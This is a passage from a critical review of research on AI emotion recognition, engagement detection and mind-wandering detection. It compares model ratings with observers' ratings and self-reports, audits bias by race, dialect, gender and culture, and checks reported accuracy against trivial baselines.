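MuSE contains 273 monologues of about two minutes each, and the speakers rated their own valence and activation right after each one. Observers rated shorter segments of about 12 seconds. In IEMOCAP, both kinds of rating cover segments of about four seconds, and the speakers gave theirs after watching recordings of themselves. The table shows concordance correlation coefficients (1 is perfect agreement, 0 is none) for the speech model, WavLM:

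| | Natural monologues (MuSE) | Acted conversations (IEMOCAP) |
|---|---|---|
| Activation: observers and speakers | −0.04 | 0.56 |
| Activation: model and observers | 0.48 | 0.61 |
| Activation: model and speakers | 0.03 | 0.53 |
| Valence: observers and speakers | 0.30 | 0.78 |
| Valence: model and observers | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Valence: model and speakers | 0.26 | 0.42 |

On the natural monologues, the model's activation ratings agreed fairly well with those of observers (0.48) but hardly at all with those of the speakers (0.029). The human observers' ratings matched the speakers' no better, so the low agreement was not due to a flaw in the model. People who sounded excited did not report feeling more excited than people who sounded calm. The different lengths of the rated passages do not explain this, because the agreement between observers and speakers on activation fell to −0.18 when El-Tawil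 and colleagues averaged the observers' ratings over each whole monologue.

The models were better at judging valence (how pleasant the speakers felt), especially those that read a transcript. Two of these scored 0.62 and 0.64 against the observers' ratings and about 0.31 against the speakers' own. OpenAI's free language model gpt-oss-20B, which wasn't trained specifically for the task, scored 0.34 against the speakers' ratings. The human observers scored 0.30 against the same ratings, or 0.35 after averaging. On this measure, the text models judged valence about as well as human listeners did, but neither did very well.

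Acted speech gave much higher agreement, for at least two reasons. Actors try to make emotion audible, and speakers who rate recordings of themselves are partly observers, since they can hear how angry they sounded. A developer who tested only on IEMOCAP would conclude that the gap between felt and perceived emotion is small. Further training on IEMOCAP's self-reports did not help the speech model with natural speech, and its agreement with the MuSE speakers on valence dropped from 0.26 to 0.04.

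The most encouraging result is that a model's emotion ratings agreed more closely with speakers' own when the content mattered more to the speaker, which El-Tawil and colleagues call personal significance. They had gpt-oss-20B score every sample for personal significance from 1 to 5, based partly on whether the speaker was describing something real or hypothetical. On the MuSE monologues with a score of 5, agreement between the same model's valence ratings and the speakers' own reached 0.8. It was 0.49 at a score of 4 and close to zero at 1 or 2. In IEMOCAP, agreement was 0.7 at a score of 5 and about 0.25 at the lowest scores.

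If this holds up, a model could identify when its guesses are more reliable. But one of the tested models scored the samples for significance, and people checked only a random 10% of its scores for obvious errors. The significant monologues may also have been the most emotional ones. Agreement is easier to achieve when some speakers feel very good and others very bad than when everyone feels much the same. El-Tawil and colleagues report almost no correlation between significance and valence, but that rules out only a steady rise or fall. Very happy and very unhappy monologues could both have scored high on significance, leaving little overall correlation. The finding is also of limited use for lessons and routine work calls, most of which contain little of great personal significance.

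### A robot that watched people's reactions

*I'm Not Mad, Just Focused* (Hong, Kulić and Tian, 2026), a study of a vision model, supports the same conclusion, though less clearly. It first used 36 videos of a robot handing tools and materials to people building a bird feeder. Sixty crowd workers and Gemini 2.5 Flash described in a sentence or two what each person was feeling. The researchers converted the descriptions into lists of numbers that represent their meaning and measured how similar the lists were. The average similarity between the model's descriptions and the observers' was 0.860.

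In a second experiment, 40 people packed bags of candy with the help of another robot, which was made to stop too far away on some deliveries. They wrote down how they felt after each attempt. Across 317 videos, the similarity between Gemini's descriptions and these self-reports averaged 0.693. Hong and colleagues conclude that the model is better at describing how people look than how they feel.

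That may be right, but the two numbers come from different people doing different tasks, and nobody collected observers' descriptions of the second set of videos. Participants also reported their emotions after the delivery was over, when a moment of irritation might already have passed or seemed silly. Both numbers look better than they are because of the scale. In the first experiment, a much simpler system that produced outputs like "neutral person, scissors, chair" scored 0.771 for similarity to the observers' descriptions. When the researchers restricted Gemini to a single emotion word, it was not significantly better than the older face classifier.

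The robot also used Gemini's description to adapt its apology, and 31 of the 40 participants preferred this to a fixed apology. Gemini had not described the feelings of those 31 significantly better than those of the other nine (0.697 against 0.678). Users' satisfaction with a system that responds to their emotions is therefore poor evidence that it reads those emotions accurately.

### What agreement with observers implies about feelings

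A company may have only a study showing that its model agrees with observers, and hope that this says something about feelings. Suppose that the model's ratings correlate at 0.8 with observers' ratings, and that observers' ratings correlate at 0.3 with self-reports. If a and b are these two correlations, the correlation between the model and the self-reports must lie between

ab − √((1 − a²)(1 − b²)) and ab + √((1 − a²)(1 − b²))

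Here ab is 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24. The square root is √(0.36 × 0.91), or about 0.57. The correlation can therefore be anything from about −0.33 to 0.81.

The range is wide because the model's ratings do not follow the observers' exactly. Part of each rating reflects what observers see, and the rest reflects whatever else the model has picked up. If the rest follows people's feelings, perhaps because the model detects a tremor that listeners miss, the correlation with self-reports could be as high as 0.81. If it tends to move in the opposite direction from their feelings, the correlation could be negative. If it is unrelated to their feelings, the correlation is 0.24, which is the most natural guess for a model that has learned only to copy observers. At this correlation, assuming bell-curve distributions, a person whom the model rates above average has about a 58% chance of actually feeling above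 average.

Improving a model's score on the usual benchmarks barely changes this. If the model's correlation with observers rose from 0.8 to 0.9, a simple estimate of its correlation with self-reports would rise from 0.24 to 0.27. A model that copied observers perfectly would correlate with self-reports at 0.3, the same as the observers. To predict self-reports better than people do, a model would need to use information that people don't, and its developers would need self-reports to show that it did.

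### Errors by race

A model can also be wrong more often about some people than about others, which an average can hide. *Racial Influence on Automated Perceptions of Emotions* (Rhue, 2018) tested two commercial services, Face++ and Microsoft's Face API, for this problem, using 400 official portraits of professional basketball players from the 2016–17 season. The players were all men of similar age and fitness, in similar clothing and facing the camera, so few differences other than race could explain a gap.

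Rhue reports in *Emotion reading tech fails the racial bias test*, published in The Conversation, that Face++ rated Black players as twice as angry as white players on average, and Microsoft's service rated them as three times as contemptuous. She then compared players with similar smiles. Face++ gave Darren Collison and Gordon Hayward almost the same smile score, 48.7 and 48.1 out of 100. But it rated Hayward's expression as 59.7% happy and 0.13% angry, and Collison's as 39.2% happy and 27% angry.

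Face++ rated Black players as angrier however much they smiled. With Microsoft's service, the gap appeared when the expression was ambiguous and vanished as the smile widened. A Black employee assessed by Microsoft's service could avoid the error by smiling more, but having to do so is a burden. In an article from her university (Smith Brain Trust, 2022), Rhue cites research suggesting that Black workers already have to exaggerate positive emotions for others to see them as equally positive.

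Rhue studied only men, and the services have presumably changed since 2018. Khan and Stinson used newer models and more groups. They ran two models, one trained on AffectNet and one on RAF-DB, on FairFace, a set of 108,000 faces labeled by the race that observers perceived. They then checked a sample of 2,650 predictions for smiling faces that the models had labeled angry, sad, disgusted or contemptuous. Among faces with these negative labels, 23.4% of white faces were smiling, compared with 33% of Black, 35.2% of Indian, 35.6% of East Asian and 37.7% of Southeast Asian faces. Latino and Middle Eastern faces did not differ significantly from white faces. The gap was larger for expressionless faces, which made up 32.7% of the negative labels for white people and 51.2% for Black people. Every group differed significantly from white people on this measure.

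These results fit Rhue's, but the comparison has a flaw. The percentages are shares of the negative labels, so they depend on how many people in each group were smiling. Suppose a model treats everyone alike, giving a negative label to 10% of smiling faces and 50% of the rest. If 60 of 100 photos in one group show smiles, the model gives negative labels to 6 smiling faces and 20 others, so 23% of its negative labels fall on smiles. If 75 of 100 photos in another group show smiles, the expected counts are 7.5 and 12.5, and the share is 38%. To rule this out, Khan and Stinson needed to compare how often each group's smiling faces received a negative label. Rhue avoided this problem by matching players by their smiles, so her study is better evidence of unequal treatment. Theirs is a reason to suspect that unequal treatment extends to other groups and newer models.

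According to Khan and Stinson, a likely cause is that only 4% of the training images they sampled showed people with the darkest skin tones. That was too few to test whether the annotators had also labeled those faces less fairly.

### Errors by dialect, gender, age and culture

Labels can hide a model's bias as well as cause it. *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (Dorn, Chance and colleagues, 2025) studied tweets from Los Angeles, some of them rich in features of African American Vernacular English, a dialect in which "You're a fool" is often a friendly joke. For the dialect-rich tweets, the researchers counted only the labels of African American annotators who speak the dialect. In a sample of 875 tweets, SpanEmo, a popular emotion classifier, wrongly found anger in 25% of the ordinary English tweets that contained none, compared with 60% of such tweets in the dialect-rich group. GPT-4o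 mini made fewer of these errors overall, but it made them 2.8 times as often for dialect-rich tweets as for ordinary English ones, and it missed joy four times as often.

The exact rates are uncertain because only three annotators spoke the dialect, and only one or two of them judged each tweet. The researchers also counted anger as present whenever SpanEmo gave it a score of at least 0.05, a low threshold that produces many false alarms in any dialect. But they used the same threshold for both groups of tweets, and the other leading models showed similar gaps. For anger, disgust and joy, the models' labels matched those of annotators from outside the community more closely than those of annotators within it. A test that used only outsiders' labels would therefore have overstated the models' accuracy. A school that uses software to scan pupils' messages for anger has the same problem if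 none of the people who labeled the test data talk like its pupils.

The evidence on gender is much weaker. For *Gender Bias in Emotion Recognition by Large Language Models*, Herbert, Sun and colleagues (2025) took 1,000 written descriptions of photographs and made a second version of each that changed only the person's gender. Six language models then chose from 26 emotions for each version. Three of the six, including GPT-5 mini, showed no significant difference on any emotion, although the paper concludes that most of the models are biased on at least one. There were four significant differences in 155 tests, fewer than the eight or so that chance alone would produce at the usual 5% threshold, so the results are consistent with no bias.

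These results do not prove that the models have no gender bias, however. The researchers compared only the total number of times each emotion appeared. If a model chose "anger" only for women in some descriptions and only for men in others, the differences could cancel out in the totals. The models were also not given any images of faces. Earlier work that Herbert and colleagues cite found stereotyped answers when researchers asked a language model what emotion a person of a given gender would feel in a given situation.

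In a related experiment, reported in *Emergence of Hierarchical Emotion Organization in Large Language Models* (2025), GPT-4o wrote scenarios for 135 emotions, and Llama 3.1 named the emotions in the roles of different kinds of people. Llama was less accurate in the roles of people from underrepresented groups, and least accurate as a Black woman with a low income. In the role of a Hindu, it often labelled other negative emotions as guilt. This shows that the model's answers reflect stereotypes about how groups of people feel, but not how often it would misread an actual Hindu worker. Accuracy was also measured only against the emotions GPT-4o was supposed to describe.

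The face audits don't show how age affects the models' readings, because Rhue chose players of similar age and Khan and Stinson compared only race and skin tone. There is reason to expect problems with children, since adults agree less about children's expressions and the child datasets are tiny compared with AffectNet. But a school that wants to know a product's error rate for eight-year-olds would have to measure it.

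Culture affects what an event means to people as well as how they express themselves. White lanterns suggest mourning in much of East Asia and may look peaceful or festive elsewhere. For *Tears or Cheers?* (2026), Dai, Shen and colleagues collected 1,566 such situations in seven languages and had at least five native speakers of each language say what the person in the situation would feel. Of the 17 models they tested in January 2026, Gemini 2.5 Flash had the best average on the text questions, 47%. It was right 58% of the time in English and 36% in Japanese. Using the local language did not reliably help. Google's Gemma 3 matched Japanese speakers' answers 30% of the time when asked in Japanese and 44% when asked in English.

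The totals are low partly because Dai and colleagues kept only situations for which AI models had given different answers in different languages. Everyday situations would be easier. The gaps between languages are more informative than the totals, and they matter for newer systems that use the setting as well as the face, because those systems have to account for what the setting means to the person in it.

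### Autistic people's expressions

Autistic people are one group whose expressions may not match the training data. Keating, Sowden-Carvalho and colleagues (2026), in *Mismatching Expressions*, used motion capture to record 4,896 expressions of anger, happiness and sadness by autistic adults and a matched group of non-autistic adults. The two groups differed in which parts of the face they moved and in how those parts moved over time. The researchers controlled for face shape and for alexithymia, a difficulty in identifying one's own emotions that is more common among autistic people.

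*Hidden social and emotional competencies in autism spectrum disorders* reports that autistic and non-autistic participants mostly used the same facial action units, but at different intensities. Both groups lowered their brows in anger, but the autistic group did so more strongly. At rest, only the autistic participants had slightly raised lip corners.

Neither study tested emotion-recognition software. But a program trained on the faces of non-autistic people could mistake an autistic pupil's neutral face for a faint smile, or mild annoyance for rage. Adjusting the software for each person might help with differences in the intensity of expressions, but it would help less if the facial movements themselves differ. It would also require the pupil to disclose a diagnosis or the school to collect a personal baseline.

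### The limits of self-report

People's reports of their own feelings are somewhat unreliable, which weakens most of this evidence against emotion-reading models. People forget, choose words loosely and use rating scales differently. Someone who rates a two-minute monologue with a single number has to sum up every change of mood in it. People with alexithymia may not know what they feel.

Random errors of this kind make correlations look smaller. The observed correlation is roughly the true one multiplied by the square root of the product of the two measures' reliabilities. If self-reports have a reliability of 0.6 and observers' ratings one of 0.8, the multiplier is √0.48, or 0.69, and an observed correlation of 0.30 corresponds to a true one of 0.43. The link between felt and perceived valence may therefore be moderately stronger than it appears. The correction does little for activation,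 because the observed agreement in the MuSE monologues was slightly below zero. With those reliabilities, a true correlation of 0.5 would still show up as 0.35.

Some researchers hope to replace self-report with measurements of the brain. *Bridging the behavior-neural gap* (2025) reports that a multimodal AI model captured how the brain organizes emotions more accurately than people's own ratings did. This seriously challenges the idea that self-reports are the best available standard. But the model analyzed videos, not the people watching them, to estimate what emotions the videos evoke, such as anger at a clash between police and protesters. A model that accurately predicts that a video makes people angry may still be unable to tell which of 30 people in a room is angry.

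Whether self-report is the right standard also depends on what the software is said to measure. If a company says its software measures how friendly a shop assistant seems to customers, the right test is against the customers' impressions, not the assistant's private mood. If the company says the software detects stress, a test against onlookers' guesses is not enough. Self-reports are needed too, alongside other signs such as what the person was facing at the time and how well they slept or worked.

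Self-reports have to be honest, which is easier to arrange in a laboratory than in an office. An employee who expects a manager to see the answer has good reason to say that everything is fine. If the software then labels the employee as stressed, the software may be wrong or the employee may be hiding stress, and the employer has no way to tell which.

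## How engagement is rated, and whether the ratings track learning

Engagement has behavioral, emotional and cognitive parts, so anyone building a dataset has to decide which to rate, how finely, and who should do the rating.

### Four datasets and their labels

For *DAiSEE* (2016), Gupta, D'Cunha and colleagues filmed 112 people through webcams and cut the recordings into 9,068 ten-second clips. They wanted better training data partly because a commercial program, Affdex, had rated a person in their videos as attentive even when the person's eyes were closed. Ten crowd workers rated the engagement in each clip on four levels, from very low to very high. *Automatic Assessment of Students' Classroom Engagement with Bias Mitigated Multi-task Model* (2025) explains that four levels leave raters no neutral middle option.

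According to *Human-in-the-Loop Annotation for Image-Based Engagement Estimation* (2025), an algorithm then merged the workers' votes, giving more weight to workers it estimated to be reliable. It based that estimate largely on how often a worker agreed with the others, so the votes of a worker who noticed something the rest had missed could count for less. Gupta and colleagues also compared the crowd's labels with a set made by psychologists.

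Singh, Hoque and colleagues (2023), in *Do I Have Your Attention*, used experts instead. Their dataset, EngageNet, has about 11,300 ten-second clips of 127 people watching short videos on subjects such as cryptocurrency and Schrödinger's cat. Three experts assigned each clip to one of four levels:

- Not Engaged: often looks away from the screen and seems uninterested.
- Barely Engaged: fidgets, for example, or hardly opens their eyes.
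- Engaged: seems interested and appears to like the content.
- Highly Engaged: appears entirely attentive and glued to the screen.

The majority rating stood, and another expert settled the cases in which all three raters disagreed. "Engaged" is mostly about enjoyment and "Highly Engaged" about staring, so the levels do not measure increasing amounts of one thing. A viewer who laughs at a joke and then looks away to think about it does not clearly fit any level.

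In two smaller datasets, the labels come from the viewers. PAFE asked 15 students every 40 seconds during an online lecture whether they were focused. Experts then reviewed the answers and removed those that conflicted with a student's visible drowsiness. In DREAMS, 32 people rated their own engagement every 40 seconds while watching clips chosen to evoke different emotions.

Vedernikov (2026), in *PriorNet*, tested one model on all four datasets and reported higher scores than the earlier models in the comparison:

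| Dataset | People | Labeled material | Source of the label | PriorNet's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAiSEE | 112 | 9,068 ten-second clips | Ten crowd workers | 69.1% accuracy |
| EngageNet | 127 | 11,311 ten-second clips | Three experts | 73.6% accuracy |
| PAFE | 15 | 1,100 moments in a lecture | The students, with expert checks | Weighted F1 of 0.78 |
| DREAMS | 32 | 781 segments of 40 seconds | The viewers | Weighted F1 of 0.52 |

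Weighted F1 averages the F1 of each category, giving more weight to common categories. The datasets can't be ranked by these scores, because choosing between "focused" and "not focused" is easier than choosing among four levels.

Datasets in the wider field vary even more. In their 2022 review of 30 datasets, Khan and colleagues found labels for single video frames, for segments of up to 30 minutes and for whole sessions. Some datasets had two categories and others had as many as six levels. Some labels covered only behavior, some covered only emotion, and many datasets were labeled without specifying which part of engagement was meant. For one dataset, nine students rated 20-minute videos without being told what "engagement" meant. A bored pupil who finishes a worksheet would count as engaged in a dataset where the label depends only on staying on task, but as disengaged in one where it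 also depends on motivation.

Very few of the datasets used a questionnaire or scale that psychologists had validated. *OPEN* (Abedi, Safa and colleagues, 2025) counts 31 datasets in the same review. Observers alone labeled 21 of them, learners alone labeled seven, and both labeled three. The datasets had an average of 47 participants, and every recording came from a single session, so they don't show how a learner's engagement changes over a term.

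### How often raters agree

Singh and colleagues report a weighted kappa of 0.73 to 0.79 for each pair of EngageNet's raters, which researchers usually call substantial agreement. Weighted kappa can be high even when raters often differ by one level, because it penalizes each disagreement by the square of its size. Confusing two neighboring levels counts only a ninth as much as confusing the highest with the lowest. If two raters each used the four levels equally often, agreed exactly on half the clips and differed by one level on the rest, their weighted kappa would be 0.80.

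For *Vision Large Language Models Are Good Noise Handlers in Engagement Analysis*, a November 2025 paper from the University of Oulu in Finland, ten people with experience in affective computing rated 50 clips from the EngageNet dataset, following its makers' guidelines. Their ratings matched the official label 46% of the time and were within one level of it 89% of the time.

The second figure is less reassuring than it sounds, because it is easy to come within one level on a four-level scale. In EngageNet as a whole, 49% of clips are labeled "Highly Engaged" and 82% have one of the top three labels. A program that ignored the video would match about 49% of the labels by always answering "Highly Engaged", and come within one level of 82% by always answering "Engaged". The 50 clips may have had a different mix of labels, but the annotators' exact agreement was probably no better than a program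 could get by always giving the same answer.

PriorNet scored 73.6% and the ten annotators scored 46%, but the model was trained on nearly 8,000 examples of how the three original raters applied the scale, while the annotators worked only from written guidelines.

One of Vedernikov's experiments suggests that such a model relies partly on whether a face is visible. When the software could not find a face in a frame, he inserted a black image to mark the face as missing. This alone raised accuracy on EngageNet from 68.9% to 71.2%, the largest gain from any single change. A face often disappears because the person has turned away, which is one of the signs that the experts used for "Not Engaged", but a student's face would also disappear if they turned away to take notes.

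### Sorting the labels with a vision-language model

The Oulu researchers also tried models that take both images and text, using small, free ones from 2024 because they could not send the videos to outside companies. With one question and a few still images, the best model matched 40% of EngageNet's labels and the others matched between 20% and 29%, where random guessing would give 25%. InternVL2 improved to 45% when it first answered 15 yes-or-no questions about the clip, and to 51% when it also saw 16 frames instead of eight. Giving every clip the most common label would also score about 51%. A larger version of InternVL2 did worse than the small one in the comparison that included both. Newer models may well do better.

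The researchers then used InternVL2 to sort the labels. For each clip, the model answers the 15 questions about gaze, facial expression, posture and distractions, such as whether the student is fidgeting or using a phone, and then chooses an engagement level. If its choice matches the human label, the clip goes into an "accepted" group, whose labels are treated as reliable. Otherwise it goes into a "rejected" group.

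On EngageNet, an older video model called TCCT-Net was right about 82% of the accepted clips and 58% of the rejected ones. We would expect this gap if many of the rejected labels were wrong, but also if TCCT-Net and the model that sorted the clips found the same ones easy because both relied on the same visible signs. The ten human annotators did the opposite, matching 42% of the accepted labels and 50.5% of the rejected ones. If the sorting had separated clear cases from doubtful ones, people should have found the accepted clips easier.

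The danger is clearer in PAFE, because its labels are based on students' own reports. InternVL2 matched the label on 243 of 340 clips. TCCT-Net matched it on only 17 of the other 97, and since there were just two possible answers, it gave the same answer as InternVL2 on the remaining 80. In some of those 80 clips, the student may have reported their attention wrongly, or both programs may have favored the more common answer. But some students may have looked attentive while thinking about something else, or looked distracted while listening. The sorting would class their labels as unreliable even though they were correct.

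A procedure can make labels more consistent without making them more valid. A program that applies one checklist to every clip removes the differences between strict and lenient raters, but it also hides the cases where a learner's state doesn't match the checklist, which are the ones a teacher most needs help with.

The researchers used the sorting in training but never replaced a human label with the model's. If the two labels differed by two or three levels, the researchers assumed the model was wrong. If the labels differed by one level, the researchers split the label, so that a clip might count as 80% "Engaged" and 20% "Highly Engaged", and introduced the clip later in training. On EngageNet, accuracy rose by at most 1.2 percentage points and fell slightly with some sets of features. On PAFE, the weighted F1 rose from 0.72 to 0.74.

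### Learners' own ratings in 2026

Two datasets from 2026 rely entirely on self-ratings and add wearable sensors. For *EduGage*, Leng, Eyal and colleagues (2026) had 16 students watch four ten-minute university videos while wearable devices recorded their pulse, movement, sweating and brain activity, and a webcam tracked their eyes. About once a minute, the video paused and the students rated how difficult it had been to pay attention, from 1 to 5. Leng and colleagues say this is narrower than engagement, since a student can be absorbed in a demanding lecture and still find it an effort to follow.

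The best model came within one point of the student's rating 83% of the time, but 571 of the 699 ratings were 1, 2 or 3, so a program that always answered 2 would have done so 82% of the time. The sensors helped more with separating low ratings (1 and 2) from the rest. The model did this correctly 71% of the time, compared with 62% for always answering "low".

Leng and colleagues also tested whether sensor data could forecast the next minute's rating. The forecasts were off by 0.76 points on average, compared with 0.62 for repeating the student's last answer. A tutoring program that can ask a student for one rating may therefore predict the next rating better from that answer than from a minute of sensor data collected afterward.

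*E3Sense* (Anupkrishnan, Sayar and colleagues, 2026) collected ratings without interrupting the videos. Thirty people each watched three videos of about 12 minutes and, after each one, rated their engagement in each fifth of it, which gave 450 ratings. They wore a headband that recorded brain activity and glasses that tracked their eyes, and half of them also had sweat sensors on the forehead. For those 15 people, the best model came within one level of the person's own rating 75% of the time, compared with 63% for always giving the most common rating. Both figures give each level equal weight, so the model could not score well just by ignoring the rarer low ratings. This is better evidence than EduGage's that sensors help predict engagement ratings, though it comes from few people and only four videos.

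Interviews showed that the participants had not all rated the same thing. One judged engagement by whether the video taught something new, another by whether their thoughts had drifted, and a third by whether they wanted to know more. Of the 18 people who gave a definition, seven mentioned learning or understanding, five attention, and eight interest or emotion, with some mentioning more than one. When Anupkrishnan and colleagues gave a second model these definitions, its predictions were within one level of the participants' ratings 71.5% of the time instead of 64.6%. That model had 20 inputs and only 18 people to learn from, so the gain may not hold for other people. Even so, the interviews show that a class average of such ratings can combine different experiences. The study did not test what participants learned.

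### Do engaged-looking students score higher?

The best-known attempt to connect visible engagement with test results is *The Faces of Engagement*, by Whitehill, Serpell and colleagues (2014). They filmed 34 students as they used software that trains cognitive skills. Observers rating the students' engagement agreed almost perfectly when telling low from high (a kappa of 0.96) and moderately when using four levels (0.56). Their ratings correlated at 0.47 with the students' scores on a test after the training. Test scores from before the training correlated with the later scores at 0.44, so ratings based on a student's face predicted the later score about as well as the earlier score did.

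This is evidence that students who look engaged tend to perform better, but it is weaker evidence that they learn more. A student who is already good at a task may look more absorbed in it and score higher afterward without having improved. The sample was also only 34 students, so the observed correlation of 0.47 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about 0.16 to 0.70.

EngageNet asked viewers two questions after each video. That allows only three possible scores, and without a test beforehand nobody can tell which answers a viewer learned from the video.

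EduGage has a better measure of learning. Students took a five-point quiz before and after two of their four videos, and Leng and colleagues calculated how much of the possible improvement each student had achieved:

learning gain = (score after − score before) / (5 − score before)

A student who went from 2 to 4 would have a gain of 2/3. The researchers averaged the gains and the attention ratings for each of the study's eight videos. Videos that students found harder to attend to had lower gains, with a correlation of −0.75.

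That is a large correlation from very little data. Sixteen students took quizzes on two videos each, so each video's average gain comes from about four students. With only eight videos, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.10 to −0.95. The difficulty of the material could also explain the link, since a dense lecture on X-ray diffraction may be both hard to follow and hard to learn from. Comparing videos also cannot show that the students who struggled most with a given video learned least from it. Leng and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits and call the result preliminary. The result is also based on the students' own ratings, so it does not directly test the sensor model's estimates.

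### Trained observers and records of clicks

Another line of research began in classrooms where pupils use educational software. Observers there follow the Baker Rodrigo Ocumpaugh Monitoring Protocol (BROMP). As Khan and colleagues describe it, an observer watches one pupil with a side glance for up to 20 seconds, records the first clear state in a phone app and moves on to the next pupil. The observer records behavior (such as on task or off task) separately from emotion (such as boredom, confusion, frustration or "engaged concentration"). To qualify, observers must reach a kappa above 0.6 in training.

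BROMP observers have more information than someone rating a ten-second clip of a face. They see the pupil's posture, hear what the pupil says and can watch what the pupil does in the software, so they can tell a frown at a hard problem from a frown at a neighbor. But they have to decide on the spot, cannot check the decision later and see each pupil only briefly, and their presence may change how the class behaves. In another protocol, HELP, experts label recordings of the pupil and the screen instead. Khan and colleagues note that HELP's developers did not show that removing the observer from the room improved the labels.

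Researchers can also match each observation to the software's log of what the pupil was doing in those seconds. They then train a detector to infer the observer's label from the log alone, using signs such as long pauses, repeated errors and requests for hints. Once trained, the detector can run on a whole year of schoolwork without a camera or an observer.

*Affective States and State Tests* (Pardos, Baker and colleagues, 2014) compared detectors' estimates of pupils' engagement, boredom and frustration while using ASSISTments, a mathematics tutoring program, over a school year with their results on an end-of-year state mathematics exam. Pupils rated higher on engaged concentration did better on the exam, as did those rated higher on frustration. Boredom was associated with lower results when it occurred during problem solving, but with higher results when it occurred while the program was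 leading pupils through a problem step by step. A dashboard that always treated boredom and frustration as warnings would therefore have flagged some pupils who went on to do well.

A year of work and an exam that the researchers did not design make this a much stronger test of predictive value than one session with a short quiz. It is weaker evidence that the detectors recognize emotions, because the logs also show how many problems a pupil gets right and how much help the pupil needs. Both would predict a mathematics exam result whatever the pupil felt. A detector that labeled struggling pupils "bored" could predict low results without detecting boredom. To show that the emotion estimates add something, researchers have to check whether those estimates improve a prediction that already uses the pupil's answers.

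Logs are more reliable for behavior that shows up in the clicks. In *Off-Task Behavior in the Cognitive Tutor Classroom* (2004), Baker, Corbett and colleagues studied pupils who "gamed the system", for example by clicking through the hints until the software gave away the answer. Gaming was much more strongly linked to poor learning than any other off-task behavior they observed, such as chatting. A pupil who games the system may face the screen, lean forward and click busily, so a rater who saw only the face and followed rules like EngageNet's could easily call the pupil highly engaged. The log would show that the pupil opened hint after hint without taking time to read them.

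Logs are of little use when learners click rarely. A student who listens to a lecture for 20 minutes leaves almost no record, whether following closely or having given up. Cameras and body sensors have their clearest potential use there, but the studies linking this kind of engagement score to test results are the ones with 34 students and eight videos. A short quiz during the lecture would record answers and directly measure some of what the engagement score is supposed to predict.

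## Detecting mind wandering from cameras, eye movements and brain signals

Mind wandering often has no visible sign, so researchers have to ask students what they were thinking about. Those reports are the only standard for checking a mind-wandering detector.

Mind wandering takes up about 30% of study time, according to a meta-analysis cited in *Automatic Mind Wandering Detection in Educational Settings* (Bodonhelyi, Curinier and colleagues, April 2026). The paper reviews the research and then tests 13 kinds of model on 14 datasets using the same procedures.

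### Looking and thinking

In *Characterizing Learners' Complex Attentional States During Online Multimedia Learning*, Chandran, Howatt and colleagues compared where 101 people looked during an online physics lesson with what they were thinking about. An eye tracker recorded each person's gaze, and a camera they wore filmed what was in front of them. The researchers later replayed each moment when someone had looked away for two seconds or more and asked what the person had been doing.

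The learners looked away from the lesson about 21% of the time. For roughly 90% of that time they were still working on it, for example by taking notes or thinking about a problem. A program that treated looking away as inattention would have been wrong for roughly 90% of the time it flagged. Learners who knew they were on camera may have exaggerated their effort, but many were visibly writing.

People can also look at the lesson while thinking about something else. About every two minutes, learners saw the question "Were you zoning out?" on the screen, and they answered yes 23% of the time. Chandran and colleagues estimate that people spent only 2% of the lesson looking at the material with their minds elsewhere, but they counted just the 15 seconds before each "yes". Because the questions came at roughly random moments, the 23% is probably a much better estimate of how much of the lesson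 people missed.

### Thought probes and self-caught reports

*How few and far between?* describes the basic thought-probe method, in which the researcher interrupts a task and asks whether the person's mind was on it just before the interruption. The alternative is the self-caught report, in which people press a key whenever they notice that their mind has wandered.

There is good evidence that answers to probes are informative. *Testing the construct validity of competing measurement approaches to probed mind-wandering reports* (Kane, Smeekens and colleagues, 2021) reviews studies in which people reported more mind wandering during easy tasks than hard ones, and made more errors just before reporting it. The reports also correlate with changes in pupil size and brain activity, which people are unlikely to know about and so could not use to make up a plausible answer.

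But probes can change what they measure. Kane and colleagues describe three studies that varied how often probes appeared. In two, people reported less mind wandering when probes were more frequent, and in the third, frequency made no difference. People also report more mind wandering right after a mistake, perhaps because they infer from the mistake that their mind had wandered. In a live lecture, probes interrupt everyone, and *Individualized pattern recognition for detecting mind wandering from EEG during live lectures* points out that a lecturer who knows when a probe is coming may time the material around it.

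Self-caught reports avoid the interruptions, but people cannot report a lapse they don't notice. This affects the labels in the Colorado dataset, for which students read a scientific text in a laboratory. According to *From the Lab to the Wild* (Bühler, Bozkir and colleagues, 2024), each mind-wandering video clip lasts 10 seconds and ends four seconds before the student pressed a key to report it, so that a model cannot simply detect the moving hand. The "on-task" clips come from times when the student had not reported anything, so some probably show mind wandering that the student never noticed.

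Studies also define mind wandering differently. For their new dataset, Bodonhelyi and colleagues told students to press the space bar whenever they were no longer following the video. That would include students who were still puzzling over the previous step of a calculation, whom most definitions exclude.

Some researchers have had experts label videos instead, but *EEG complexity measures for detecting mind wandering during video-based learning* notes that this works only when the signs are obvious. In that study, an experimenter watched the participants by webcam and triggered some of the probes when they showed clear signs of mind wandering or concentration. This yields more examples of each state, but the added examples are unusually visible, so a detector may score better on this dataset than in ordinary use.

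Errors in these reports, like errors in self-reports of emotion, can make a detector look less accurate than it is. This may partly explain some of the low scores below.

### Facial video of new people

Bodonhelyi and colleagues trained their models on 80% of the people in each dataset, used another 10% to adjust them and tested them on the rest. For facial video, the models received measurements such as head position, gaze direction and muscle movements. The table shows the model with the highest F1 on each dataset. It also shows the F1 of a program that ignores the video and flags every clip as mind wandering:

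| Dataset | Task | Best model's F1 | F1 from flagging every clip | Best model's AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado | Reading in a laboratory | 58.7% | 56.1% | 60.0% |
| Korea | Watching a lecture at home | 42.6% | 40.2% | 55.5% |
| Germany | Watching a lecture in a laboratory | 61.2% | 59.3% | 33.2% |

A program that flags everything has a recall of 1, and its precision equals the base rate p, so its F1 is 2p/(1 + p). The base rates for the whole datasets are 37.5%, 24.3% and 40.5%. The table uses the slightly higher rates among the people in the test, which the published scores imply were about 39%, 25% and 42%. The best models beat the program that flags everything by only two to three percentage points, and some of that lead may be luck because each was the best of many models.

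The paper's own comparison with chance makes the models look better. It reports how far each model got from chance to a perfect score:

(F1 − chance) / (1 − chance)

The best video models scored between 23% and 33% on this measure. Chance here means the F1 of a program that flags clips at random, as often as mind wandering occurs. If mind wandering occurs in a proportion p of clips, that F1 is p. But a program that flagged every clip would score p/(1 + p) on the same measure, or between 20% and 30% on these datasets.

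Some of the models seem to have done this. The neural network's recall on the Colorado and Korean videos averaged 60% over five runs, with a standard deviation of 49 points. Those figures, and its average F1, are what would result if it had flagged every clip in three runs and none in the other two.

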